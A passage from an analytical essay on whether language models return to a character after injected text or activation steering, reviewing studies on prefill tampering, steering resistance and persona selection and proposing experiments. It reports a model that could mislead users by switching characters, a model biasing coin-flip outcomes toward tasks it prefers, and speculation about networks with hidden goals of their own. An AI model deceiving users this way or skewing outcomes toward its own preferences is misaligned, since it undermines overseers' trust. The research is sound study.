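The style of the inserted text mainly affected whether models recognized it. When another model reworded the text without changing its argument, the odds of recognition rose 4.7-fold to 22.7-fold in the three Claude models, while reversion hardly changed. When Opus wrote the text to imitate its own ordinary answers, recognition fell from 34% to 6% for altered reasoning and to zero in the other two places. Reversion also fell, but by less. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception, because its recognition depended on the direction of the argument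 rather than the style.

The researchers also had a model classify the reasons Opus gave for its suspicions. When the reasoning had been altered, 97% of the explanations mentioned the odd format, chiefly the visible block of reasoning, which Opus rarely produces for casual questions. The block is good evidence of tampering, but it has no bearing on which games the speaker likes.

### Are these reversions what inference predicts?

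The character here is the default assistant, and the context before the inserted text is a single question, so the evidence for indie games is a prior from training. If Opus would normally choose them 97% of the time, that prior favors them by 3.5 nats, and inserted text that provides 3.5 nats of evidence against them makes the two options equally likely. A reversion rate of 48.6% would then be unsurprising. But we could explain almost any rate this way, because nobody measured how much evidence the inserted text provided.

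We learn more from runs that varied the strength of the model's original preference. Wang and colleagues repeated the test on questions that Opus had answered less consistently. Reversion rose steeply with the consistency of the original preference, while recognition stayed flat. They also tried 331 questions about morality and the model's own conduct, again keeping only those with consistent answers. Reversion after altered reasoning rose to 86.8%, even though recognition fell nearly to chance. A stronger prior should have this effect. However, a model with the goal of expressing its own opinions might also revert more often when those opinions are firmer, so the trend supports the inference account without counting against a goal.

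The inserted text also varied in strength. The researchers asked for altered reasoning that hedged and stopped before a conclusion, but for opening sentences that stated the other option clearly. Opus reverted more often after the hedged reasoning, as we would expect if hedging is weaker evidence. However, a model that is still reasoning also has more room to change its answer, which could contribute to the difference. In the third condition, an experimenter wrote the user's request for a "final answer", which suggests that the earlier answer was open to revision. This request may have encouraged reversion in the same way as a scripted question from the lighthouse interviewer.

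Opus's reversion rate rose by 17 to 45 percentage points when the conversation began with a warning that some of the assistant's text might not be its own. This fits the model in which a span may come from a foreign source. If the chance of foreign text rises from 1% to 50%, the most that a well-matched span can count against the speaker drops from 4.6 nats to 0.7. But the warning also told Opus not to let foreign text steer it, so the increase may come from Opus following that instruction.

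In 28% of runs, Opus recognised an inserted opening and still kept to it, which is harder to reconcile with that model. A predictor that knew the opening was foreign should have given it little weight. But the researchers asked about tampering only after the reply, and their question raised the possibility. Opus recognised tampering less often when they asked without mentioning insertion, and it recognised altered reasoning over 90% of the time when they let it think first. Opus may therefore have worked out more when asked than it had inferred while writing.

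How Opus reverted also depended on whether the inserted text was the opening of its current reply or a complete earlier answer. Among 596 reversions, 63% contained a phrase such as "actually" or "on reflection", 40% gave the usual answer without comment, 27% explicitly corrected the earlier position, and 5% broke off with something like "wait" (some did more than one of these). One inserted opening praised colour-coded folders and stopped in the middle of a comparison with text labels. Opus finished the sentence with "cannot match" and then wrote that it would actually lean towards text labels. After a complete earlier answer, Opus most often reverted without comment, and it never began with "wait". This fits the earlier distinction between the speaker and the local state, since the same speaker has to finish or break off a sentence already under way before changing position, but can answer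 a new question directly.

Opus sometimes explained a change of mind that had never happened. After praise of manicured lawns was inserted into its reply, it chose a wildflower garden and added that its first answer had leaned towards "what's conventionally valued". Opus hadn't given that answer, so it couldn't have known the reason for it. The remark is what someone who seemed to have changed their mind might plausibly say.

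Models rarely disavowed the foreign text unless somebody asked. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues had 14 models continue conversations in which a reply from another source had replaced one of the assistant's turns. Fewer than 1% of each model's continuations mentioned tampering. In one conversation about coping with a Holocaust denier, the replacement was a passage about software, and Claude Sonnet 4 returned to the original subject as if the passage weren't there. Inference from context could lead a model to disavow such text even without a goal.

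All these reversions involve opinions, whereas the keeper's slogan is a change of manner. Wang and colleagues rewrote some inserted text in pirate dialect, which Opus recognised in 93% of runs and DeepSeek V3 in none. They don't report how often the models went on talking like pirates, but they warn that such text may draw a model into role-play. In that case, the injection would have established a new character, much as a long enough sales pitch turns the keeper into a salesman.

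### Steering a reply off its subject

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, disturbed the network directly. They asked five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet or calculate a probability. At every token of the reply, they changed the model's activations by adding a direction associated with an unrelated subject. The directions came from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into a large number of features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. The researchers adjusted the strength of each direction until first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average, compared with about 90 when no direction was added.

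In one example, the researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B towards body positions while it explained probability. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability fairly well, apart from a stray reference to a law of optics. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in this explicit way in 7.4% of 4,877 steered replies, and in 3.8% it restarted and improved on its first attempt. The other four models did so in fewer than 1%. Directions derived from random Wikipedia articles gave a similar rate, 3.6% of 278 replies, so the effect doesn't depend on the autoencoder.

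Without steering, none of the five models restarted in a combined 7,892 replies. Even if only a fifth of those replies came from Llama-3.3-70B, a restart rate of 7.4% would have produced more than a hundred restarts.

The 3.8% leaves out any reply that drifted back to the question without announcing it, and we would most expect such silent returns from a predictor whose context slowly outweighs the steering. McKenzie and colleagues tried to count them with another judge model, but it often marked a recovery where a human reader saw none, so they based no figures on its labels.

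### Does the model notice the steering or the text?

The unsteered replies were good answers and had nothing to correct, so a restart might be a response to either the altered activations or the irrelevant words already in the reply. To separate the two, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered replies in which Llama-3.3-70B had later corrected itself. They gave these to the same model as the beginning of its own reply and let it continue without steering.

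The model restarted in 7.0% of runs after openings of 500 characters and in 11.3% to 13.5% after longer ones. Under continuous steering, it restarted in only 2–3% of replies to the same questions. About 95% of the unsteered restarts led to a better answer, compared with about 50% of the steered ones. The model therefore doesn't need to detect that somebody is changing its activations in order to restart. When a user has asked about probability and the reply is about lying down, a writer sometimes stops and starts again.

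The comparison probably exaggerates the difference in restart rates, because the openings came from replies that had already led to a restart and may have been unusually likely to cause another. Still, the unsteered runs show that off-topic text alone can cause a restart.

These runs are also a kind of injection experiment, with large injections of five hundred characters, or roughly a hundred tokens. The model openly corrected itself in at most one run in seven, and the published rates don't show how many of the others returned to the question without acknowledging the error.

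### The other half of the improvement

Many replies stay on the subject after a restart, even though the steering continues. The obvious explanation on the inference account is that steering shifts the prior odds towards body positions by a fixed amount, while each on-topic sentence adds evidence that the text is about probability.

McKenzie and colleagues used 447 successful recoveries to test how much of the improvement comes from recent on-topic text. They scored the relevance of three kinds of text, all written under steering. Replies with no help averaged 8.7. When the model continued from a clean, on-topic passage as long as the text that had followed the restart, its continuation averaged 30.4. The text that had originally followed the restart averaged 54.5. The clean passage raised the score by about 22 points, compared with about 46 for the original recoveries, so recent on-topic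 text seems to account for only about half of the improvement. The researchers consider the other half the main thing left to explain.

Selection could explain much of this difference. A run entered this test only if its second attempt scored higher than its first, and the 54.5 is the score of those second attempts. The continuations from clean passages were not selected this way. Under steering, only about half of restarts led to an improvement. If the failed half had scored 8.7, like replies with no help, the average over all restarts would be about 32, almost the same as the 30.4 after a clean passage. The failures might have scored higher than that, and they may also have come from questions on which a clean passage would have helped less. A fair comparison would generate and score new continuations from just after the words "wait, that's not right" in every restart, successful or not.

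The clean passage may also have been a poor match in other ways. If it had already answered the question, the model had little left to add, so its continuation could wander. The main experiments also used a repetition penalty, which makes words less likely once they have appeared. It discourages more talk of sitting and standing after a failed attempt about body positions, but discourages the vocabulary of probability after a clean passage about probability. If the researchers used the same setting in this test, it favoured the original recoveries.

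The user's question explains less. The researchers steered only the tokens of the reply, so the question stayed undisturbed in the context. It explains why a restart leads back to probability rather than to some third subject, but it was present in all three conditions, including the one that scored 8.7.

What the model has learned about self-correction is a better candidate explanation. According to McKenzie and colleagues, nobody had trained Llama-3.3-70B to correct itself, unlike models that learn to reason at length before answering. But people often correct themselves in ordinary text, and they usually do better afterwards. "Wait, I made a mistake" is therefore evidence that the speaker has rejected the digression, while an on-topic passage without a mistake gives no such evidence. McKenzie and colleagues also mention that the corrective wording may be stronger context than a generic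 passage. An experimenter could test this by inserting the same phrase into steered replies that hadn't restarted. If those replies improved as much as the ones that recovered spontaneously, no further mechanism would be needed to explain the recoveries.

### More restarts, but no better ones

McKenzie and colleagues found two ways to make models restart more often. The simpler was an instruction to stop and get back on track after noticing a digression. It raised Llama-3.3-70B's restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7% and its rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 14.8%. About half of the restarts succeeded with or without the instruction.

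The other was training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote examples in which an assistant strays from the question, admits it and starts again. In one, an explanation of fractions turns to Roman aqueducts. The researchers trained the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on mixtures of these and normal answers. In the self-correction examples, they trained it only on the text from the admission onwards, so that it wouldn't learn to stray. The more self-corrections the mixture contained, the more often the model restarted under steering, but the share of restarts that succeeded didn't change.

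McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the training may have taught the outward behaviour without the underlying ability, or that continued steering limits how good any second attempt can be. If the spontaneous restarts had succeeded because of some special internal monitoring, adding many imitations should have lowered the average success rate, but it stayed flat. This argument is weak because the untrained 8B model restarted so rarely that its success rate is uncertain, though the instruction had the same effect on the 70B model. A high recovery rate can mean only that the text makes restarting more likely.

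The researchers also looked for the parts of the network that produce restarts. They compared its features on correct and shuffled question-answer pairs and picked out 26 that differed. Switching these off reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Switching off random, similarly active features produced no reduction. On 20 new questions, successful recoveries fell from 12 in 239 replies to 9 in 238, a difference too small to mean much on its own.

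Some of these features were more active on mismatched answers, and others on correct ones. McKenzie and colleagues decline to call them a monitoring circuit. A pure predictor would need features like these too, because to predict "wait, that's not right" it must represent, in some form, that the answer doesn't fit the question. The ablation shows that the features contribute to restarts, but not whether they serve a goal of staying on the subject.

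### A restoring force that may not be one

A third study appears to measure a pull back to character directly. In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) told Llama-3.1-8B to write as Nurse Reyes, a terse emergency nurse with thirty years' experience, and asked her why a sourdough starter had died. At every token, they measured how far the activations in a late layer were from those typical of Priya, an anxious beginner programmer, and pushed them towards hers. By the next token, the activations had moved back almost exactly as far as they had been pushed, in nearly the opposite direction. Sun and colleagues call this the model's "restoring force".

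The architecture alone would produce this result. A push at layer 28 can affect only the layers above it and the choice of the next word. For the next token, the network computes layer 28 again from the layers below, which the push never reached. The push therefore disappears, which looks like a return movement of equal size even though the network has computed a new state rather than pulled the disturbed one back. A much weaker push in the same study fits this reading. The return was then 1.6 times the size of the push and pointed much less directly against it, as we would expect if ordinary variation between tokens were added to the disappearance of a small push.

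Sun and colleagues also varied how much of the text the model could use while they pushed. With the full context, it mostly remained the nurse ("I'm a nurse, not a baker") and sounded only a little anxious. When it could attend only to the previous generated token, it produced broken fragments of Priya's apologies, and when it had access to none of its own reply, it wrote gibberish. This suggests that the text helps keep the model in character. But each condition had only five samples, and the push grew stronger as the context shrank.

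### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests the inference account's central prediction, a trade-off between the length of the context and the size of the injection. Wang and colleagues disturbed the opinions of a default character, whose support comes from training and can't be lengthened or shortened the way an interview in the context can. McKenzie and colleagues disturbed the topic, and the same assistant was speaking before and after. Sun and colleagues used a character set by the context, but they altered its activations and inserted no text.

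The missing experiment would use characters that exist only in the context, such as the keeper. It would vary the length of the interview and the length of the injected block independently, and find the break-even injection for each length of interview. With the invented figures from the lighthouse example, the variants of the account predict quite different results:

| Variant | After 100 tokens | After 400 tokens | After 1,600 tokens |
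|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed speaker, all evidence counts in full | 2.5 | 10 | 40 |
| Fixed speaker, only the keeper's evidence grows more slowly (α = 0.5) | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Speaker can change (0.001 per token) | about 2 | about 2 | about 2 |
| Words may be foreign, from a well-matched source | none | none | none |

Real characters won't supply exactly 0.05 nats per token, so the pattern along each row matters more than the numbers.

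The experiment would need many characters and many kinds of injection, since results from one keeper and one slogan could be a special case. The longer interviews would need new evidence. The precautions for testing the ceiling on recovery, which are marker words, unscripted questions and a temperature of 1, would apply here too. Some runs should contain equally long injections that favour neither character, to show how much of the effect comes from the interruption. The experiment also requires a model whose token probabilities are available, such as Llama-3.3-70B or another openly available model.

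## Is the account still goalless if the inferred character has goals?

The lighthouse keeper has been an easy case for the inference account because he doesn't want anything. Suppose the 400-token interview instead shows a keeper with a goal. The harbour board plans to switch off his lamp in April, and he is determined to get a warning about the reef into print. Whatever the interviewer asks, he brings the conversation back to the reef, trying a new approach each time the subject changes. When an experimenter starts his next answer with "Amazing views, book today", he continues, "and come before April, because after that there'll be no light to bring you in."

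A predictor that has inferred this man will predict that he keeps finding new ways to return to the reef, because that is how he behaves. Inference can therefore produce recovery that meets most philosophical criteria for pursuing a goal. It then seems odd to call the explanation goalless, since the man in the text has a goal.

### Three claims about where the goal lies

The text may simply *portray* a man with a goal. A printed novel does the same, and nobody credits the paper with ambitions.

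The network may also *plan for the character* by working out what would serve his purpose in order to predict what he will say. It may not need to do this in a familiar situation, because it has seen many campaigners mention dates and drownings. But if the interviewer announces that her magazine prints nothing about the harbour board, the network may have to work out that the keeper could slip a mention of the reef into a story about his grandfather in order to predict him well.

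Or the network may have a *preference of its own*. It would then make some outcome, such as the keeper staying in the text, more likely than the context warrants.

The inference account is goalless only in the sense that recovery doesn't require the network to have a preference of its own. It assumes that the character is portrayed as having a goal, and it is compatible with the network planning how the character would reach it. The word "goalless" is misleading if it suggests that the network never works out how to reach a goal. A chess program can look for White's best move and then for Black's without favouring either side. Similarly, a network that plans for the keeper should plan equally well for the chairman of the harbour board when the chairman speaks.

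The keeper wants his warning printed, which is also different from wanting to stay in character. He might drop his terse manner and flatter the interviewer to get it printed, and a classifier that scored terseness would record a failure to recover. Some characters do aim to keep up a manner, such as a smuggler posing as a keeper, or an assistant described in its training text as steady under pressure. A predictor would have such characters defend their persona actively, even ingeniously, but the goal would still belong to the character rather than the predictor.

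### Goals in the service of prediction

A model's training text rarely states what its writers believed or wanted. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that models still sometimes infer rough, partial versions of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these shape what the models write. To illustrate this, he trained a small network on 10,000 articles from an imaginary encyclopedia. Some of its writers believed one set of propositions, some believed another, and some believed both sets, including the propositions that contradicted each other. Each article had a single, unnamed author.

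Of the articles the network then generated, 31% fitted the first type of author, 33% fitted the second, and 36% fitted only the authors who believed everything. A linear readout of the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average state for the first type, it wrote that author's propositions 89% of the time. He concludes that the network as a whole is not an agent with something to communicate, because it contradicts itself from one article to the next.

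These imaginary authors have beliefs but don't want anything. To examine desires, Andreas turns to a test made up of questions that people on the internet usually answer wrongly. A prompt that described a wish to be truthful and attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith raised the share of true answers from about 38% to 58%. A prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. Describing a goal evidently changes the text, but the test didn't include a search for the goal inside the network.

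The evidence for planning in Andreas's paper is weaker. In one example, a character has eaten a colleague's lunch, and a version of GPT-3 has the character hide the theft by refilling the lunchbox from a vending machine. The refill serves the character's aim, though the model might have picked up the idea from similar stories. Andreas also doubted that a network with a fixed number of layers could do planning in general, because planning often needs an open-ended search. Today's reasoning models can write out long plans before they answer, so some of the planning for a character may happen in that text.

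In *Simulators*, Janus argues more directly against the network having a preference of its own. Janus proposes the *prediction orthogonality thesis*, which holds that a predictor can simulate characters with any goals, who pursue them well or badly, up to the limit of the predictor's own ability. On this view, the network would simulate a character with the opposite goals just as readily, and it may also put obstacles in a character's way because stories contain obstacles. The keeper may argue brilliantly and still be on the relief boat in March. What he tries to do is evidence of his own goal, but a preference of the network's would show in how the story turns out for him.

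Janus's reason is that pretraining doesn't score the network on the consequences of anything it writes, so nothing rewards it for influencing later text. This includes steering towards text that is easy to predict, which a network with the goal of predicting well might do. The argument is about incentives, so it doesn't rule out a preference arising by accident.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, agree that the underlying simulator has no goals. They compare a model's character to the secret object in a game of twenty questions. A model playing the game doesn't choose an object at the start, so if the user asks for the answer and then regenerates it, the model may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. The keeper's motives may be just as unsettled. Asked why he cares about the reef, he might say in one run that his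 brother drowned there and in another that he fears for his pension. The context establishes that he wants the warning printed, but not why.

Shanahan and colleagues limit most of their argument to models that have not been further trained with reinforcement learning. They say that after such training, the distinction between the simulator and its characters may start to break down.

### From operating system to shoggoth

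Marks and colleagues extend this picture to trained chatbots with their *persona selection model*, in which later training selects and refines one of the network's many characters, the assistant. They ask whether the assistant is the system's only source of *agency*, which they define roughly as having preferences about future states, reasoning about consequences, and acting to bring about the preferred states.

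They describe a range of possible answers. One is named after the *shoggoth*, a tentacled monster that wears the assistant as a mask. Their discussion concerns the assistant, but the views can be applied to the determined keeper:

| View | Where goals may lie | What could happen to the keeper |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only in the characters, which the network runs as a neutral engine | He fights for the lamp because such a man would |
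| Router | Partly in a simple mechanism that chooses between characters | He returns if he holds the user's attention; otherwise the salesman stays |
| Actor | In another human-like character who is playing him | A faithful actor changes nothing; an unfaithful one has him plead for the actor's own cause |
| Narrative | In an implied author or the direction of the story | He accepts a bribe in the last chapter, though he never planned to |
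| Shoggoth | In the network itself, whose aims may be quite unlike a human's | He stays only while playing him is useful |

The actor and narrative views can fit the inference account, because a predictor can also infer a hidden actor or a plot from text. The shoggoth view contradicts it, at least if the network's aims bring the keeper back.

It is harder to say whether the router, which selects the character to simulate, has a goal. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a network can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer well but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, Bob doesn't know the results and Alice never gets the question, so the system misleads the user although neither character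 does. This switching may count as a small preference of the network's own, but it needs no planning and may not carry over to situations unlike those in training.

Some evidence counts against a strong shoggoth, a network with steady aims of its own. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat format, it continued as though the line came from a data file. If the network had such aims, they would probably show outside conversations too. However, when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the heading and first step of instructions for making anthrax, again outside any conversation, it changed the subject every time, which a pure text predictor would not do. The operating system view can explain this as a content filter, which changes the output without pursuing anything. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations do much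 to decide between the views. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also leaves open whether later training gives models goals beyond producing plausible text.

### Training that rewards results

In reinforcement learning, the model generates text, receives a score, and becomes more likely to write whatever scored well. Its output now affects its training, so the premise of Janus's argument no longer holds. As Marks and colleagues point out, networks that started from random settings have learned superhuman chess and Go this way, without human games to imitate. Goal-directed behaviour therefore doesn't have to come from a simulated character.

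They still expect chatbot training to rely mainly on characters, because the pretrained network already has them, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb into wings and flippers. They think this may change as the amount of reinforcement learning grows. It grew substantially in 2025, but they didn't find that the assistant's character became a worse guide to behaviour that year.

*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* is more doubtful about extending this picture to reinforcement learning. It describes training on example replies as routing the model towards helpful characters, Bob and Alice, and away from rude Larry, who remains in the model's repertoire. One reason for doubt is that imitation favours text that resembles the examples, whereas reinforcement favours any text that is rewarded.

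*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* describes what heavy reinforcement might add to a model. A model can learn to write an answer, say "wait", write a different one, and choose the best. To do this, it needs machinery for avoiding repetition, comparing answers with the question, and deciding when to stop, and none of this machinery belongs to a character. The character affects only which answers the model produces and which one it chooses. For example, a robot with a friendly character would reject a plan to get to the coffee machine by kicking a baby out of the way. The essay argues that reinforcement will also add its own biases, so a superintelligent model's values would differ from those a human would have grown into. One commenter replies that the motivations strengthened during training would mostly persist.

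The search described in the essay needs a standard for judging answers. If the standard is what the character would choose, the network is still planning for the character, even though the search machinery isn't part of him. The network has a preference of its own only if the standard becomes something else, such as a high score. The essay gives reasons to expect this change but no experiment that shows it.

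Reinforcement could also produce recovery more simply. A model rewarded for correct answers might learn to say "wait" after anything out of place, including injected text. That habit would serve the trainers' purpose whether or not the network represented the purpose anywhere. (The restarts of Llama-3.3-70B suggest that the habit may not even need reinforcement.)

Such explanations fit the default assistant much better than the lighthouse keeper. An experimenter has just invented the keeper, so no reward in training ever depended on his survival. A preference for him would have to come from something more general, such as a tendency to preserve whichever character is speaking.

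### If the behaviour is the same

Someone might object that if a model behaves exactly as a determined agent would, it hardly matters whether the determination belongs to a character or to the network. Shanahan and colleagues concede much of this. They write that once a model can send email or move money, the distinction between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot". The objection is right about the harm in such cases, since a fraud victim loses the same money whether or not the fraudster was only a role.

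It is wrong about other situations. Compare a network that only predicts with one that also adds one nat to the log odds in the keeper's favour. The first row of the table is the original fixed-speaker interview after the five-token slogan:

| Keeper's probability from the context | Returns if the network only predicts | Returns if the network favours him by one nat |
|---|---|---|
| 99.995% | 99.995% | 99.998% |
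| 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 1% | 1% | 2.7% |

No practical experiment could tell the two networks apart in the ordinary interview. They differ when the context is ambiguous. With a preference of this strength, they differ less when the text has replaced the character, as when the keeper has died and a cheerful successor is answering his letters. A network with a much stronger preference would often return to writing as the dead keeper. Similar behaviour in ordinary interviews is therefore weak evidence that two networks would behave alike elsewhere.

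In this calculation, a one-nat preference for the keeper has exactly the same effect as a prior on which keepers are 2.7 times more common, so the answers alone can't distinguish them. Letting the model write more than the answers could. A mistaken prior about who is speaking shouldn't change how the harbour board votes, but a preference for the keeper's success might. Marks and colleagues found a similar effect in a chatbot that predicted coin flips that suited its assistant.

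Stories often end well for their heroes, however, so a favourable vote could just reflect the genre. The experimenter could write a second version in which the chairman is the hero and has good reasons to switch off the lamp. A network that had only learned how stories go should now favour the chairman. If the keeper still did better than is usual in such stories, genre wouldn't explain the result.

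If two networks gave the same probabilities in every possible context, we would predict the same behaviour from both, even if only one had a preference. They would differ only in how they work.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers could look for the keeper's aim in the network's activations, but finding it wouldn't show whether the aim belonged to the keeper or the network. The encyclopedia network had an internal state for the author that Andreas could read and change, yet the network had no preference among the authors' causes. Andreas also describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's representation of a full beaker so that it represented an empty one. The model then never wrote an instruction to pour from the beaker. Planning for a character and acting on a preference both require internal states that guide the choice of action in this way.

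Experimenters would learn more by changing the network's representation of the keeper's aim and seeing whose behaviour changes. Finding that representation present while the chairman speaks proves little, because the network needs to track the keeper's aim in order to predict the chairman's replies. Suppose the experimenters strengthen the aim. If the keeper argues harder, and the board becomes more likely to agree only to the extent that his better arguments justify, the aim is working as the keeper's own. If the chairman also forgets his papers and a shipwreck happens to prove the keeper right, the change seems to be acting on the story's outcome. Crude steering can affect unrelated text, so the experiment would also need comparison runs that strengthen the chairman's aim by the same amount.

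Comparing a network before and after its later training could also help. Marks and colleagues report that most of the features researchers can identify carry over from pretraining, and that one study found that fewer than 1% were specific to the trained chatbot. They also describe a feature in GPT-4o that controls much of the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training on bad examples. It also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, which suggests that the misbehaviour draws on characters the network had already learned to represent.

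They warn that this evidence may be skewed, because features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones. Even a few new features could also have a large influence, since a router could be very small. In the Olympics example, a detector trained on lying characters would probably find nothing, because Bob isn't lying. To find the source of the deception, researchers would have to examine what makes the network switch from Alice to Bob.

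## Which patterns of recovery would the account fail to produce?

Most experimenters can't strengthen an aim inside a network, so they have to judge from what the model writes. Without further restrictions, nothing a model wrote could refute the inference account, because for any pattern of behaviour we can imagine a character who behaves that way and give him a prior probability of one. If a model returned to the keeper only on Tuesdays, we could fit Bayes' rule to this by claiming that the model had inferred a keeper who is himself only on Tuesdays, but that wouldn't explain the behaviour.

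Goal-based explanations have the same weakness. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that for any behaviour, one can construct a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) that the behaviour maximises.

The inference account rules out a pattern of recovery only if the researcher fixes the candidate characters, their prior probabilities and their ways of speaking before the test. The researcher can get most of this from the model. Long interviews with the keeper alone and the salesman alone show how probable each word is from each man. The opening lines of an interview, before the speaker has revealed much, show each man's prior probability. A separate set of injections shows how readily the model infers a change of speaker or a foreign source. The researcher can then write down the predicted return rates for new injections before trying them.

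Anyone who explains a result by adding a character after the test has to show that the character is probable enough, given the text, to account for how often the result occurs. Suppose the added character is a stubborn keeper who always comes back, and one keeper in a thousand is like that. If he is no more likely than other keepers to have produced the text so far, he can account for only about one run in a thousand. Sampling more runs doesn't raise that share, because each run starts from the same text. If the result occurs in 30% of runs, the explanation requires something in the text to have raised his probability to about 30%.

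With these restrictions in place, at least seven patterns of recovery would be hard for the account to produce.

### Too many returns

An exact predictor would return to the keeper no more often than the keeper's probability after the injection. Suppose that probability was 60% but the keeper returned in 90 of 100 runs, while ambiguous interviews without an injection drifted only to 66%. The best explanation that doesn't involve a goal would then be that the model expects interrupted speakers to resume.

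An experimenter can test this reply by swapping the two men, so that dry remarks interrupt a long interview with the salesman. If the model predicts that any interrupted speaker will resume, the salesman should gain as much as the keeper did. If only the keeper gains, that explanation fails. Equal gains would still be ambiguous, because a goal of preserving whoever was speaking first would also help both men.

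### Returning against the evidence

If the speaker is assumed to be fixed, twelve injected tokens reduce the keeper's probability to 2%. A model that still returned to him in 40% of runs would be going against the evidence in its context. But a model that treats the slogan as foreign text could return after a single injection of any length, so the experimenter should make the change of speaker part of the story. The interviewer could thank the keeper, mention that he has gone home, and introduce Mr Dunn, who sells boat trips. Dunn then talks happily for 200 tokens, and the interviewer calls him by name. If his answers still shrink to a few words about fog, the model has returned to a character whom the text has plainly replaced.

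Copying could explain this without a goal, because the keeper's answers are still in the text. The experimenter could remove most of the copyable wording by replacing the keeper's half of the interview with a third-person summary, such as "He said little, and didn't seem to mind the winters." Dunn's transformation would then be much harder to explain by copying. The default assistant is a poor subject for this test because training has made it a likely speaker in almost any text.

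### Going beyond the undisturbed course

Suppose the keeper's answers average 8 words and the salesman's 30. A predictor that assigns some probability to each man being the speaker should produce answers that average between 8 and 30 words. If the answers after the slogan averaged 4 words, no weighting of the two averages would explain it.

Compensation that matched the damage would be stronger evidence of a goal than overshooting alone. A marble released on the side of a bowl rolls past the bottom without having a goal, and people who have just sounded silly often become curt for a while without any change of character. Suppose the undisturbed keeper warns about the reef in about 6 of 20 answers, spread evenly. The experimenter replaces the keeper's first ten answers with remarks about his dog, which removes about three warnings. If the keeper then gives six warnings in the last ten answers,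 instead of the usual three, he has made up the whole loss. If the experimenter instead adds three extra warnings to the first half, a keeper who compensates should give almost none in the second.

The best reply that doesn't assume a goal is that conversations have a set of subjects to cover, so a subject that hasn't come up yet is more likely to come up later. The experimenter can measure this tendency in undisturbed runs where the keeper happens to neglect the reef in the first half, by checking how far he catches up in the second. If the network treats injected text like any other text, he should catch up by the same amount after an injection. Only catching up beyond that amount would need another explanation.

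### Finding another route

A system that pursues a goal should find another way when the usual one fails. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues had the open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small grids to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. But it was also drawn to keys in grids where they were useless, so a habit of picking up keys would explain part of its behavior at the door, although it succeeded in many other grids too.

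Failing to find a route doesn't rule out a goal either. Arghal and colleagues used the model's activations to reconstruct a rough map of where it represented the walls, the goal and itself. Many of the model's wrong moves would have been the best ones if this map had been accurate.

An experimenter can block some of the keeper's ways back without changing the story. Suppose the model continues as the keeper with a probability of 60% and as the salesman with a probability of 40%, and half of the keeper's continuations begin with "Fog" or another word that the salesman never uses first. If the experimenter sets the probability of those opening words to zero, 30 of the original 100 percentage points remain for the keeper and 40 for the salesman, so an exact predictor should return to the keeper in 30/70, or 43%, of runs. A system that aims to bring him back could make up for the lost openings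 in later words and stay near 60%.

The keeper's own determination can't explain such a result, since nothing in the story has blocked him, but a general drift towards the keeper could. To measure that drift, the experimenter could block opening words that both men use equally often. Without drift, the keeper's rate should stay at 60%, so the experimenter would measure how far it rises above that.

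### Precautions

Suppose the transcript opens with a note in which an editor explains that the tourist board added a cheerful sentence to the keeper's fifth answer. The editor wrote the note after the interview, so the keeper can't have read it. Yet in his fourth answer, the keeper remarks that anything cheerful under his name will be somebody else's work. If the model writes such remarks much more often with the note than without it, it isn't simply predicting what a man in the keeper's position would say.

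The model may be predicting what a writer would make the speaker say. Writers who know what is coming often have a character drop a hint, and models may also be careless about which facts a character could know. Neither explanation requires the precaution to be effective, so the experimenter could compare two notes. In one, the board leaves an interview alone if the speaker has already disowned the board's additions. In the other, it adds the sentence regardless.

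This comparison follows a definition by Kenton and colleagues, which *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts. They define an agent as a system that would act differently if it knew that its actions affected the world differently. If the keeper's disclaimer appears mainly when it would keep the sentence out, foreshadowing explains it poorly. A trained habit could still explain it if the developers had rewarded the model for heading off tampering, but that habit should appear more in chats with the assistant than in an invented lighthouse interview.

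### Bending events outside the character's control

A character can argue, apologise or make plans, but he can't decide how a coin lands. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between two requests. Heads meant asking for the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant asking for a program to help poison a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result. Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, although it was writing the user's words, not the assistant's.

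They then built 50 variants from five tasks that the model prefers and five that it avoids, and swapped heads and tails in half of the variants. The model still gave its preferred outcome a much higher probability, while its *base model*, the network before it was trained as an assistant, usually stayed near 50%. The swap matters because models can strongly prefer one side of a coin. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, when asked to flip a coin, almost always answered "tails" in English, Chinese and Spanish but leaned towards "heads" in French.

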